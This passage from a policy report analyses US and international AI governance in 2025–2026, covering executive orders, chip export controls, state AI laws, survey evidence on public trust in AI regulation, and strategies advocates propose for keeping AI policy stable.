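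On September 29, Trump and six technology leaders signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

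The accord had no deadlines until December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by the same date. Announcements came quickly after the July hack, but the January deadline falls more than six months after it, and nothing in the accord lets the government punish a company that misses a date.

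Some of the changes were only in vocabulary, so counting policy changes by their titles would overstate how much policy changed. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programs continued and that, under Marine Corps guidance, the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same.

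### Between the election and December

On November 9, six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect electricity customers from data-center costs. The bill still needed a final vote. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, was among its sponsors, Crowell & Moring reports. Later that month, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of serious AI failures.

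Chip policy moved fastest. On October 29 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Investigators were already examining whether Megaspeed had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang later testified that he had never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but he accepted that some chips had ended up in China. Members of both parties wanted stricter controls in the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on December 3 to include three chip measures. Congress had not yet passed the package.

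One of the three bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block licenses to export chips to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. Another would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools. If the bills pass, a later president will need Congress to undo rules that presidents have until now changed alone.

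These measures predate the Megaspeed scandal, so they were not a panicked reaction to it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move to put three such measures into the defense bill in July, more than three months before the Megaspeed story. The scandal probably improved their chances without determining their content. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act may be losing its Republican backer. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him.

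### Whether statutes held while orders swung

If the stall-and-swing account is right, orders and agency rules should have changed sharply while statutes stayed the same. That is mostly what happened at the federal level. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and the diffusion rule never took full effect. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which organizes federal AI research, remained law under both presidents, and Trump's January 2025 order uses its definition of artificial intelligence. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) points out that even the order on "super intelligence" initially kept the statutory definition, because a president can change the terms the government uses but not the terms in the law.

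The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, has been less stable. Trump asked Congress to repeal it in March 2025. Congress did not, but his administration changed much of what the law did. It renegotiated some of the awards, and in August it converted money promised to Intel into a government stake of about 10% in the company.

However, no federal statute regulates the training or release of frontier models, so the comparison is between contested executive orders and laws that few people wanted to repeal. The 2020 act funds research, which both parties support. A federal licensing law might have been no more durable than the clean-energy tax credits that Republicans cut back in 2025. The evidence confirms that unilateral AI policy is easy to reverse, but we can infer less from it about how long a strict AI law would last.

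The change of president in 2021 is a better test of whether a new party always brings a reversal. Trump signed two executive orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, one on research and American leadership and one on its use by federal agencies. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders but left these two in place. In both 2021 and 2025, the presidency changed parties and the existing AI policy had been set by executive order. By 2025, however, AI had become prominent and Trump had campaigned against Biden's order. Two cases cannot settle much, but they fit the idea that reversals depend on party leaders taking opposite sides and do not follow automatically from an election.

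### Reversals with no change of party

Six federal policies changed direction clearly enough to count. Some of the choices are debatable, and a different list would give different numbers.

| Policy | Earlier position | Later position | Did a new party take the presidency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of large models | Reporting duty, October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | Yes |
| Worldwide chip licensing | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Not enforced, May 2025 | Yes |
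| H20 sales to China | License requirement halts sales, April 2025 | Licenses promised, July 2025 | No |
| H200 sales to China | Barred | Allowed for approved buyers, December 2025 | No |
| Federal review of frontier models | Biden's duties revoked, January 2025 | Voluntary access before release, June 2026 | No |
| Chinese use of chips abroad | Renting out computing power not covered | License required, November 2026 | No |

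Four of the six reversals happened without a change of party in the White House. The H200 decision is the hardest to classify because it overturned a Biden restriction that Trump had kept for almost eleven months. In the last row, the government changed its reading of the law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the export bureau had advised companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. It then issued the restriction without waiting for the bill.

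Counting reversals alone favors the skeptics too much, though, because the period just after a change of party is short. The two partisan reversals came within about four months of Trump's inauguration, or one every two months. The other four came over the next year and a half, or about one every four and a half months. On these very small numbers, policy reversed roughly twice as often just after the change of party as it did later. The partisan reversals also removed whole frameworks, while the later ones mostly changed how strict a control was.

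For a company planning its compliance, the later changes may be just as disruptive. Nvidia had to stop and restart plans for the Chinese market under a single president. A law that protects AI rules from the next party in power would do little for the company if the current president can still negotiate changes to them. Polarization may have contributed indirectly by leaving so much of AI policy to the executive, but Congress had left export controls to the executive long before AI became divisive.

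### The European Union and Britain

The European Union changed course even though its rules were set in statute. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the two main dates by sixteen and twelve months, to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first duties would have applied. The American government had similarly dropped the diffusion rule two days before it was due to apply.

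Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the original act and when it proposed the delay, and no party opposed to AI regulation had taken power in Brussels in between. Technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses and several governments complained that the rules would hold Europe back. The European Parliament had moved to the right in 2024, so party politics probably made the change easier. Still, the EU postponed duties rather than revoking them as the Trump administration did, and it left in place the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The change was nevertheless larger than one might expect for a statute that many governments had negotiated.

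Britain did not pass a frontier AI law. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models, then won a majority of more than 150 seats. A British government with a majority that large can pass almost any bill its own members accept, so American-style gridlock cannot explain the delay. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name.

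These cases show that AI rules can come late, or get postponed, without American levels of party conflict. But the change of party in the United States may have contributed to the British and European delays. British ministers reportedly hesitated to regulate American companies while the Trump administration opposed foreign AI rules, and Vance criticized European regulation in a speech in Paris in February 2025. To know how much the change contributed, researchers would need records of why ministers delayed.

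In South Korea, by contrast, severe polarization did not prevent a broad AI law when the parties agreed about AI. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024 with only one vote against, in the same month that the president declared martial law and the assembly impeached him. The law is milder than many American proposals, and the government delayed fines under it.

### What the states passed

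State legislators have been much busier with AI than Congress. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most did not concern frontier models, though laws in California and New York did. Colorado and Illinois regulated particular uses of AI.

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill from his own party in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, which is close to the balance between the parties there, although the total doesn't show how individual senators voted.

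The parties agreed more in New York. The RAISE Act, which has similar aims, passed the state senate 58–1 and the assembly 119–22 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 of the 63 senate seats and 103 of the 150 assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had the bill weakened before she signed it that December, bringing it closer to California's law. In both states, governors from the majority party cut back strict measures that lawmakers had passed.

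Neither law was a reaction to a disaster. Legislators wrote both before the hacking incidents of 2026, and California's followed a veto, an expert report and a second bill. That is more preparation than one would expect from the usual account of reactive policy, though it delayed the law by a year. Rules on companion chatbots and AI therapy look more reactive. California passed a companion chatbot law in 2025 after families blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. The same year, Illinois legislators of both parties restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy amid growing reports that people were relying on chatbots for treatment.

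Colorado replaced its law against discrimination by AI systems before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in 2024 but publicly expressed reservations. Legislators postponed it, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Democrats controlled the state throughout, but Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had both sued over the original law. A Republican administration therefore helped push a Democratic state into a change its governor already wanted.

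Republican state legislators have resisted that kind of pressure too. In Utah, Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, but he plans to bring it back. He objects to a federal bill that would override state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The Cato Institute expects more state action if Congress stalls.

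### Other reasons for the changes

Lobbying explains some of the chip decisions better than polarization does. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia fought the measure with support from the White House, and it was dropped from the defense bill. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A year later, after Nvidia had lost much of its standing in Washington, the same Congress, with the same party balance, was ready to accept tougher measures. But Republicans had also just lost an election, so Nvidia's weaker standing may not fully explain the shift.

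Companies also helped shape the September accord. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord. That would help explain why it relies on auditors the companies hire. Trump already opposed licensing, so the report doesn't show that Zuckerberg changed the administration's mind.

AI policy also depends on who wins arguments inside the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A president who listens to the Treasury one month and the Commerce Department the next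 can reverse a policy without an election. The election may still have influenced this rule, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it appeared amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. If so, the threat of investigation by the other party led to a stricter rule.

The June 2026 order was most likely a response to news about what AI can do. It concentrated on software flaws and computer crime, where AI systems had become much more capable, and a government that wanted to protect its own networks had a practical reason to see new models early. Trump had just undone his predecessor's work on the subject, so party interest would have favored leaving it alone. A president may rebuild part of what he abolished if the danger is visible enough and the new version can have a different name.

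Rivalry with China explains less, because officials have used it to defend opposite policies. Supporters of chip sales say cutting China off gives Huawei, its own chipmaker, a protected market, while opponents say the chips strengthen China's AI industry and army. The rivalry made chips important under both presidents, but it does not explain why the United States restricted sales in April 2025, allowed them by December and tightened the rules again in November 2026.

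The evidence that polarization changed AI policy is strongest for January 2025. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, did so before reviewing its effects, and kept many of the less prominent arrangements under new labels. Without a change of party, the reporting duty would probably have survived. Polarization is a weaker explanation for the absence of a federal AI law in 2025 and 2026, because Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency and disagreed among themselves about preemption. Unified Republican control ends in January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will start sending bills to a Republican president. The fate of the FRONTIER Act, whether or not Obernolte's name is on it, will then be better evidence about party conflict over AI than anything in the record so far.

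## What the evidence shows about trust and the quality of governance

Americans' confidence in their government to regulate AI depends heavily on which party holds the White House. In April 2023, under President Biden, Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters how confident they were that the federal government could "properly regulate" AI. Half of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had "a great deal" or "some" confidence. In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

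Those two surveys used different questions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) provides a better comparison because Pew used the same question under both presidents. It asked people how much confidence they had in "the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively".

| Survey | President | Answers counted | Democrats | Republicans |
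|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2023 | Biden | A great deal or some confidence | 50% | 31% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Biden | Not too much or no confidence | 54% | 70% |
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | Trump | A lot of trust or some | 36% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Trump | Not too much or no confidence | 74% | 61% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose by 20 percentage points among Democrats and fell by only nine among Republicans, so most Republicans still doubted a government run by their own party. Strong confidence was rare under both presidents. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 7% of adults had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in 2024 and 5% did in 2026.

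Most of this movement does not show in national averages. In a January poll by Fox News (2026), 36% of voters had confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 39% in 2023. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treated it as a growing loss of faith. The groups with majority confidence in 2026 were Trump's "MAGA" supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%).

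Trust in AI companies has also split by party, even though elections don't change who runs them. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, this had changed to 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. One plausible reason is the companies' closeness to the Trump administration.

Party loyalty probably explains most of this change, because few voters follow AI policy closely and the March 2025 survey came very early in Trump's new term. But a Democrat could also have lost confidence over policy, since Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for large AI models on his first day. Many Democrats still trusted a foreign regulator. In the same survey, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans.

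### Whether distrust reduces the demand for rules

There is little sign that Democrats became less keen on AI regulation as their confidence in government fell. Their support should have dropped if distrust of government made people want fewer AI rules. In Fox's 2023 poll, 82% of Democrats thought federal regulation of AI was important, and 80% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in summer 2026 that the government had done too little. The second question is a poor test, though, because distrust of the government may itself lead people to say it has done too little.

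Another question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys avoids that problem. In February and March 2026, the center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57% to 47%, and only 15% of each party chose the states. In the same weeks, Pew found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the federal government on AI. Since 57% and 74% add up to 131%, at least three in ten Democrats probably held both views. A Fox News poll that May found that 77% of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, a few months after 63% had lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly.

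Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined the link between trust and support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. The American average was 5.40.

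Lundgren and Tallberg then looked for traits that predicted stronger support. Older, richer and better-educated people supported regulation more, as did those who knew more about AI or thought it risky. Trust in government, trust in technology companies and left-right ideology made no significant difference. The finding on trust in companies fits poorly with the argument in *Regulation and Distrust* that people demand rules because they distrust businesses.

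But these results are less decisive than they look:

- They combine seven countries, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. If distrust raised support for regulation in some countries and lowered it in others, the combined effect could be close to zero.
- The calculation compares people who think AI equally risky. If distrust of companies makes AI seem riskier, and that makes people want rules, the comparison removes the effect it is looking for.
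- The ideology score came from three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. It did not record which party people supported, so it cannot show whether they followed their party's leaders on AI.
- This part of the study was exploratory. Lundgren and Tallberg had not committed to the analysis in advance, as they had for their main tests.

Their main test was a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. A proposal could aim for safety or innovation, governments or technology firms could write the rules, and the rules could be national or international. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

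A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Americans preferred safety and government rules, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but found no such difference. Because they registered this prediction beforehand, this finding is better evidence than the exploratory result that economic ideology doesn't divide people much over AI rules.

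About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. A more serious limitation for the question of trust is that none of the proposals required a sacrifice, such as accepting lower growth in exchange for safer AI. Respondents also weren't told which party's officials would enforce the rules. The experiment therefore can't test Hetherington and Rudolph's claim that distrust matters when a policy requires people to make a sacrifice.

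German data suggest that politics matters more than the seven-country study implies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help predict which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people intended to vote for a left-wing or right-wing party, and on whether they thought the EU's planned AI rules were adequate.

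Voting intention reflects party loyalty more closely than answers to a set of economic questions do, which may explain the different result. However, Cremaschi and colleagues set up the model so that political views could influence opinions on AI but not the reverse, so they assumed the direction of causation. It's also unsurprising that people who think planned rules are too strict are less likely to support legal requirements.

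### What high trust in China means

In early 2023, before most current AI rules existed, a survey by the consulting firm KPMG found that people's confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI varied widely between countries. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 86% of people in China were confident, as were 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Across all 17 countries surveyed, 71% thought AI regulation was necessary.

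The Chinese figure may partly reflect how people answer surveys. In the seven-country study, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg think this was probably a difference in response style. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals removes that problem, because they can't favor both. When they had to choose, Chinese respondents preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than people in any other country, so response style alone doesn't seem to explain their preference for government control.

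Some people may also be afraid to criticize the government. A list experiment can help to measure this. Researchers give half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the added one, and no individual has revealed their answer. If a direct question produced 86%, the difference would suggest that many people were hiding their doubts. (These numbers are invented.)

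India holds competitive elections and also reported high confidence, so fear need not explain every high score. But even sincere trust is weak evidence of good rules in a country where newspapers can't freely report the government's failures, because citizens who never hear about a dangerous AI system have no reason to doubt the officials who missed it.

### Trust and the pandemic

COVID-19 is the largest recent test of whether countries with more trust handle a new danger better. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Standard scores of pandemic preparedness did not predict countries' infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust had fewer infections, a result that held in nearly all of the study's checks.

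Bollyky and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark. More trust in government might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (plausible range 5.7% to 17.8%), and more social trust might have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Social trust may have mattered more because staying at home or wearing a mask does less good when other people won't do the same. People's trust in one another may matter less for AI rules, because those rules mostly bind a small number of companies.

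These estimates assume that trust caused the lower infection rates, but a comparison of countries cannot prove that it did. One problem is confounding, in which a third factor causes both of the things that seem connected. Suppose 50 countries have competent governments and 50 do not. People trust 80% of the competent governments and 20% of the others. Whether or not people trust them, competent governments have an 80% chance of handling a crisis well, and the others have a 20% chance.

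| | Countries | Crisis handled well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the government | 50 (40 competent) | 34 | 68% |
| People distrust the government | 50 (10 competent) | 16 | 32% |

The trusted governments do more than twice as well, although trust has no effect in this example. Corruption could produce a similar pattern in the pandemic data. Bollyky and colleagues found more infections in countries with more corrupt governments, and people have good reason to distrust a corrupt government. Researchers can adjust for the factors they have measured, but never for every relevant factor.

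Causation may also run the other way, since a government that handles a crisis badly may lose people's trust. *COVID-SCORE*, a survey in 19 countries, found that people tended to rate their government's response lower where there had been more cases per person. The correlation was −0.36, which could easily arise by chance with so few countries, but the direction makes sense. If the same thing happens with AI, people in a country with weak rules and frequent accidents will have little trust in its regulators, and researchers who survey them later could mistake the distrust for the cause of the weak rules.

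*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used survey answers collected from 2002 to 2018 and found that higher social trust was associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths. The pandemic can't have changed answers given before it began, but income, inequality or local culture could still explain both the trust and the deaths.

Studies that compare deaths by party come closer to measuring the effect of polarization. In a 2023 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched death records in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations and calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. Before all adults could get a Covid-19 vaccine in spring 2021, Republican and Democratic voters had similar excess death rates. Afterwards the rate was 43% higher among Republicans.

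The timing suggests that vaccination was the main reason for the gap, which was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates. But the records did not include each person's vaccination status, and most of the gap was in Ohio. The Trump administration funded the vaccines' development and the Biden administration distributed most of them, so agreement between administrations on a policy may not be enough if people hear different advice from sources they trust.

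Trust can also lead people to follow bad advice. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined 426 results from 67 studies and concluded that trust had been important for managing the pandemic. But they found that people who trusted President Trump did worse on outcomes such as vaccination and were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. A president's supporters might likewise ignore a warning about AI from government scientists if the president called it a hoax.

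### How much trust matters

Daniel Devine's *Does Political Trust Matter?* (2024) combines 329 results from 61 studies, with more than three and a half million observations in total. The meta-analysis converts each result to a common scale, so that studies of taxes, elections and disease can be compared. The scale is close to an ordinary correlation, on which zero means no relationship.

| Outcome | Average relationship with political trust | 95% confidence interval |
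|---|---|---|
| Following COVID-19 rules, and related behavior and beliefs | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Voting at all | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Support for government spending | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Voting for parties outside the mainstream | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |
| Protests and boycotts | 0.01 | Not distinguishable from zero |

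To see how large these effects are, suppose that half of a population trusts the government and half follows a rule. With a correlation of 0.13 between the two, about 56% of the trusting people would follow the rule, compared with about 44% of the others. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be 53% and 47%. Differences of that size could decide a close vote in Congress or slow an epidemic, but many trusting people would still disobey and many distrustful people would still comply.

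Trust may have a larger effect than the averages indicate when a policy requires people to make a sacrifice, as Hetherington and Rudolph would expect. Devine describes their hypothesis but had too few studies to test it across policies. He also describes research suggesting that trust makes people more willing to support policies whose benefits come late, as the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe would.

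Most of the evidence is weak on causation. About 77% of the results came from observational studies that did not follow people over time, 17% from studies that did, and only 6% from experiments. Devine found nearly the same average effect in the first group (0.077) as in the other two combined (0.073), which is reassuring. But the relationships were smaller in studies that adjusted for more factors, as expected if confounding explained part of them. Journals also seem to publish large effects more readily than small ones, so the true effects on support for spending and environmental policy may be smaller.

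Some better-designed studies give less reason to hope that restoring trust would improve policy. Devine cites Kyle Peyton's randomized experiments on trust in government and redistribution as an example of weak or null results. He also cites research by Goubin and Kumlin in which trust explained differences in policy views between people, but not changes in the same person's views. If that is also true of AI policy, raising someone's confidence in a regulator might do little to change which rules they support.

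The review also provides little evidence about the countries where KPMG found the most confidence in government, because just over half of its data came from Europe alone and a quarter from North America.

### Wanting rules and living with them

Together, the surveys suggest that trust has less to do with whether people want AI rules than with whether they accept the burdens, obey the rules and keep them in place. People in seven countries want AI regulated whether or not they trust their government, and many Americans who distrust their government still want it to regulate AI. The pandemic research found that trust had stronger effects, because governments were asking people to change how they lived.

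Researchers have good measures of whether people want rules for AI, but not of whether people would accept them. They could measure acceptance with a conjoint experiment that varies a rule's cost, the agency that enforces it and the president who proposed it.

AI rules mostly apply to companies. Ordinary people do not train frontier models, so their trust in government is weak evidence of whether a developer will report an accident. Evidence on reporting would have to come from enforcement, for instance from comparing the incidents companies report under California's law with those outsiders discover. Public compliance would matter more in an emergency, if officials asked people to disconnect infected computers or delete a dangerous open-weight model, and the evidence from COVID-19 is more relevant there.

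Sustained support would take longest to measure, because researchers would need to ask the same people about the same rule before and after a change of party. Annenberg has shown that interviewing people twice is practical, since 93% of its first group took part again four months later. Surveys in late 2028 and in 2029 could do the same around the next change of president. Pew's results give some reason to doubt that support would last. If people accept a costly rule only when they trust the government that runs it, overall public demand for AI regulation could stay steady while the people willing to accept such rules changed with the party in power.

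## Proposals for keeping AI policy stable in a divided country

People who want lasting AI rules disagree about how to get them. Some would keep AI safety separate from all other political causes, or keep it out of the news entirely. Others would build a mass movement or side with the Democrats. Legislators can also write rules in forms that are harder to reverse. A few researchers have tried to make partisans dislike each other less.

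The November 2026 election limits what any of these plans can achieve in Washington. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will need votes from four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto by President Trump would take votes from 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

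### Avoiding other causes

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates make a mistake when they comment on unrelated subjects such as housing, immigration or the Middle East, because they lose credibility with people who disagree. It compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether she really believed in the asteroid. Advocates can't avoid politics entirely, because they want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies, but they can avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects.

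One proposal is that AI safety organizations take no position on issues other than AI safety, that their public representatives keep their views on other causes private, and that advocates recruit champions in both parties. Under a stricter version, these organizations would support only bills with sponsors from both parties.

The strategy assumes that advocates' behavior helps determine whether an issue becomes partisan. The essay's main evidence is climate change, where activists took up many other causes and so confirmed conservatives' suspicion that climate policy was part of a left-wing package. But the author also blames fossil-fuel companies and the similarity between climate policy and what the left already wanted, and activists would have changed neither by staying silent about other causes. Caldwell and colleagues found little party division over climate in 22 of 36 countries, and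 it would be surprising if activists in all 22 had kept to climate more strictly than American activists did.

Still, a safety organization loses very little by staying silent about zoning, but it can lose much more by requiring sponsors from both parties, because that gives each sponsor a veto. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. If its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, rejects Lori Trahan's changes and withdraws, an organization with this requirement would have to abandon the bill just as it became more protective of state laws.

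One commenter on the essay thought safety advocates had already lost too much by avoiding the left. The commenter argued that the left wants to restrain AI, while the right talks about beating China, which mostly encourages a race. The commenter added that people with more left-wing instincts would have been warier of joining AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, which makes the left an awkward ally for people who think AI is dangerously powerful. The author also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

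Given the numbers in Congress, an organization has reason to work with both parties there until at least 2029. It also has reason to work mainly with Democrats in the six states where they gained full control of government in November. It could do both, although Republicans in Washington would probably notice its work with Democrats in the states.

Another commenter suggested that AI safety might divide nationalists from internationalists, as environmentalism sometimes has. Fox's May 2026 poll somewhat supports this, because the parties differed far more over coordinating with other countries than over putting the public interest first. An organization that advocates a treaty with China may therefore look partisan even if it never mentions another cause.

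### Legislating quietly

In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, published in Slow Boring in 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching. They say voters increasingly judge members of Congress by their opinion of the president. A member of the opposing party who helps pass a famous bill gives the president a success and may face a primary challenge for it. Members can safely vote for an obscure bill because nobody counts it as a success for the president.

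Their examples include a 2015 law that authorized $305 billion for infrastructure over five years, a 2020 law against money laundering, and a $35 billion investment in clean-energy research that was not presented as a climate bill. They advise advocates to find a few interested members in each party, help those members' staff, and keep the president uninvolved, because Frances Lee's research found that the parties divide more over an issue when the president champions it.

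Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a similar case for AI in *Seductive Salience*. He expects the public mood to determine what happens to prominent AI issues, so that a rise in unemployment from any cause could decide whether an AI bill passes. He thinks rules on frontier models need to be precise because a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good, and he wants technical experts and companies to settle them early. He also wants the rival political committees that spend on AI to encourage politicians to talk about other issues.

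Leicht recommends avoiding public attention for only some policies. Large payments to people who lose their jobs to AI could never become law unnoticed, so supporters of these payments need public attention. Attention also helps people block policies they oppose. Nashville artists and people worried about human extinction both helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws, though they agreed on little else.

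The evidence for quiet legislating is weaker than Bazelon and Yglesias's examples suggest, because they chose laws that had passed. Binder's data point slightly the other way, since Congress failed to act on a smaller share of the issues that drew the most editorials than of those that drew only one. And a few months after Bazelon and Yglesias's post appeared, 19 Republican senators voted for President Biden's infrastructure bill, one of the most prominent bills of the year.

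Companies can also benefit when voters aren't paying attention, because they keep lobbying. Nvidia got Senator Banks's measure out of the 2025 defense bill when few people were following chip exports, but the company had much less influence during the scandal of 2026. Eastland reports that the three chip bills barely changed during the stage when the White House usually lobbies for final edits.

But one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had already passed a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress passes the defense bill every year, and it also includes a pay raise for service members, so few legislators want to vote against it.

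AI as a whole is now too prominent for legislation on it to pass unnoticed. Democrats are planning hearings, some senators want a special committee on AI, and Trump has put his own name on several AI policies. A narrower bill might still escape notice, because much of the public's anger concerns data centers and very few voters call AI their top issue. Test standards and incident reporting are probably the best candidates. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls, which are well-known issues that already have support in both parties.

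Leicht admits that his strategy delays the public's say, but he argues that elected officials may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge their record at the next presidential election. However, voters can only judge what they know about, and a deal that gets no news coverage may not come up in the campaign.

### Building a movement

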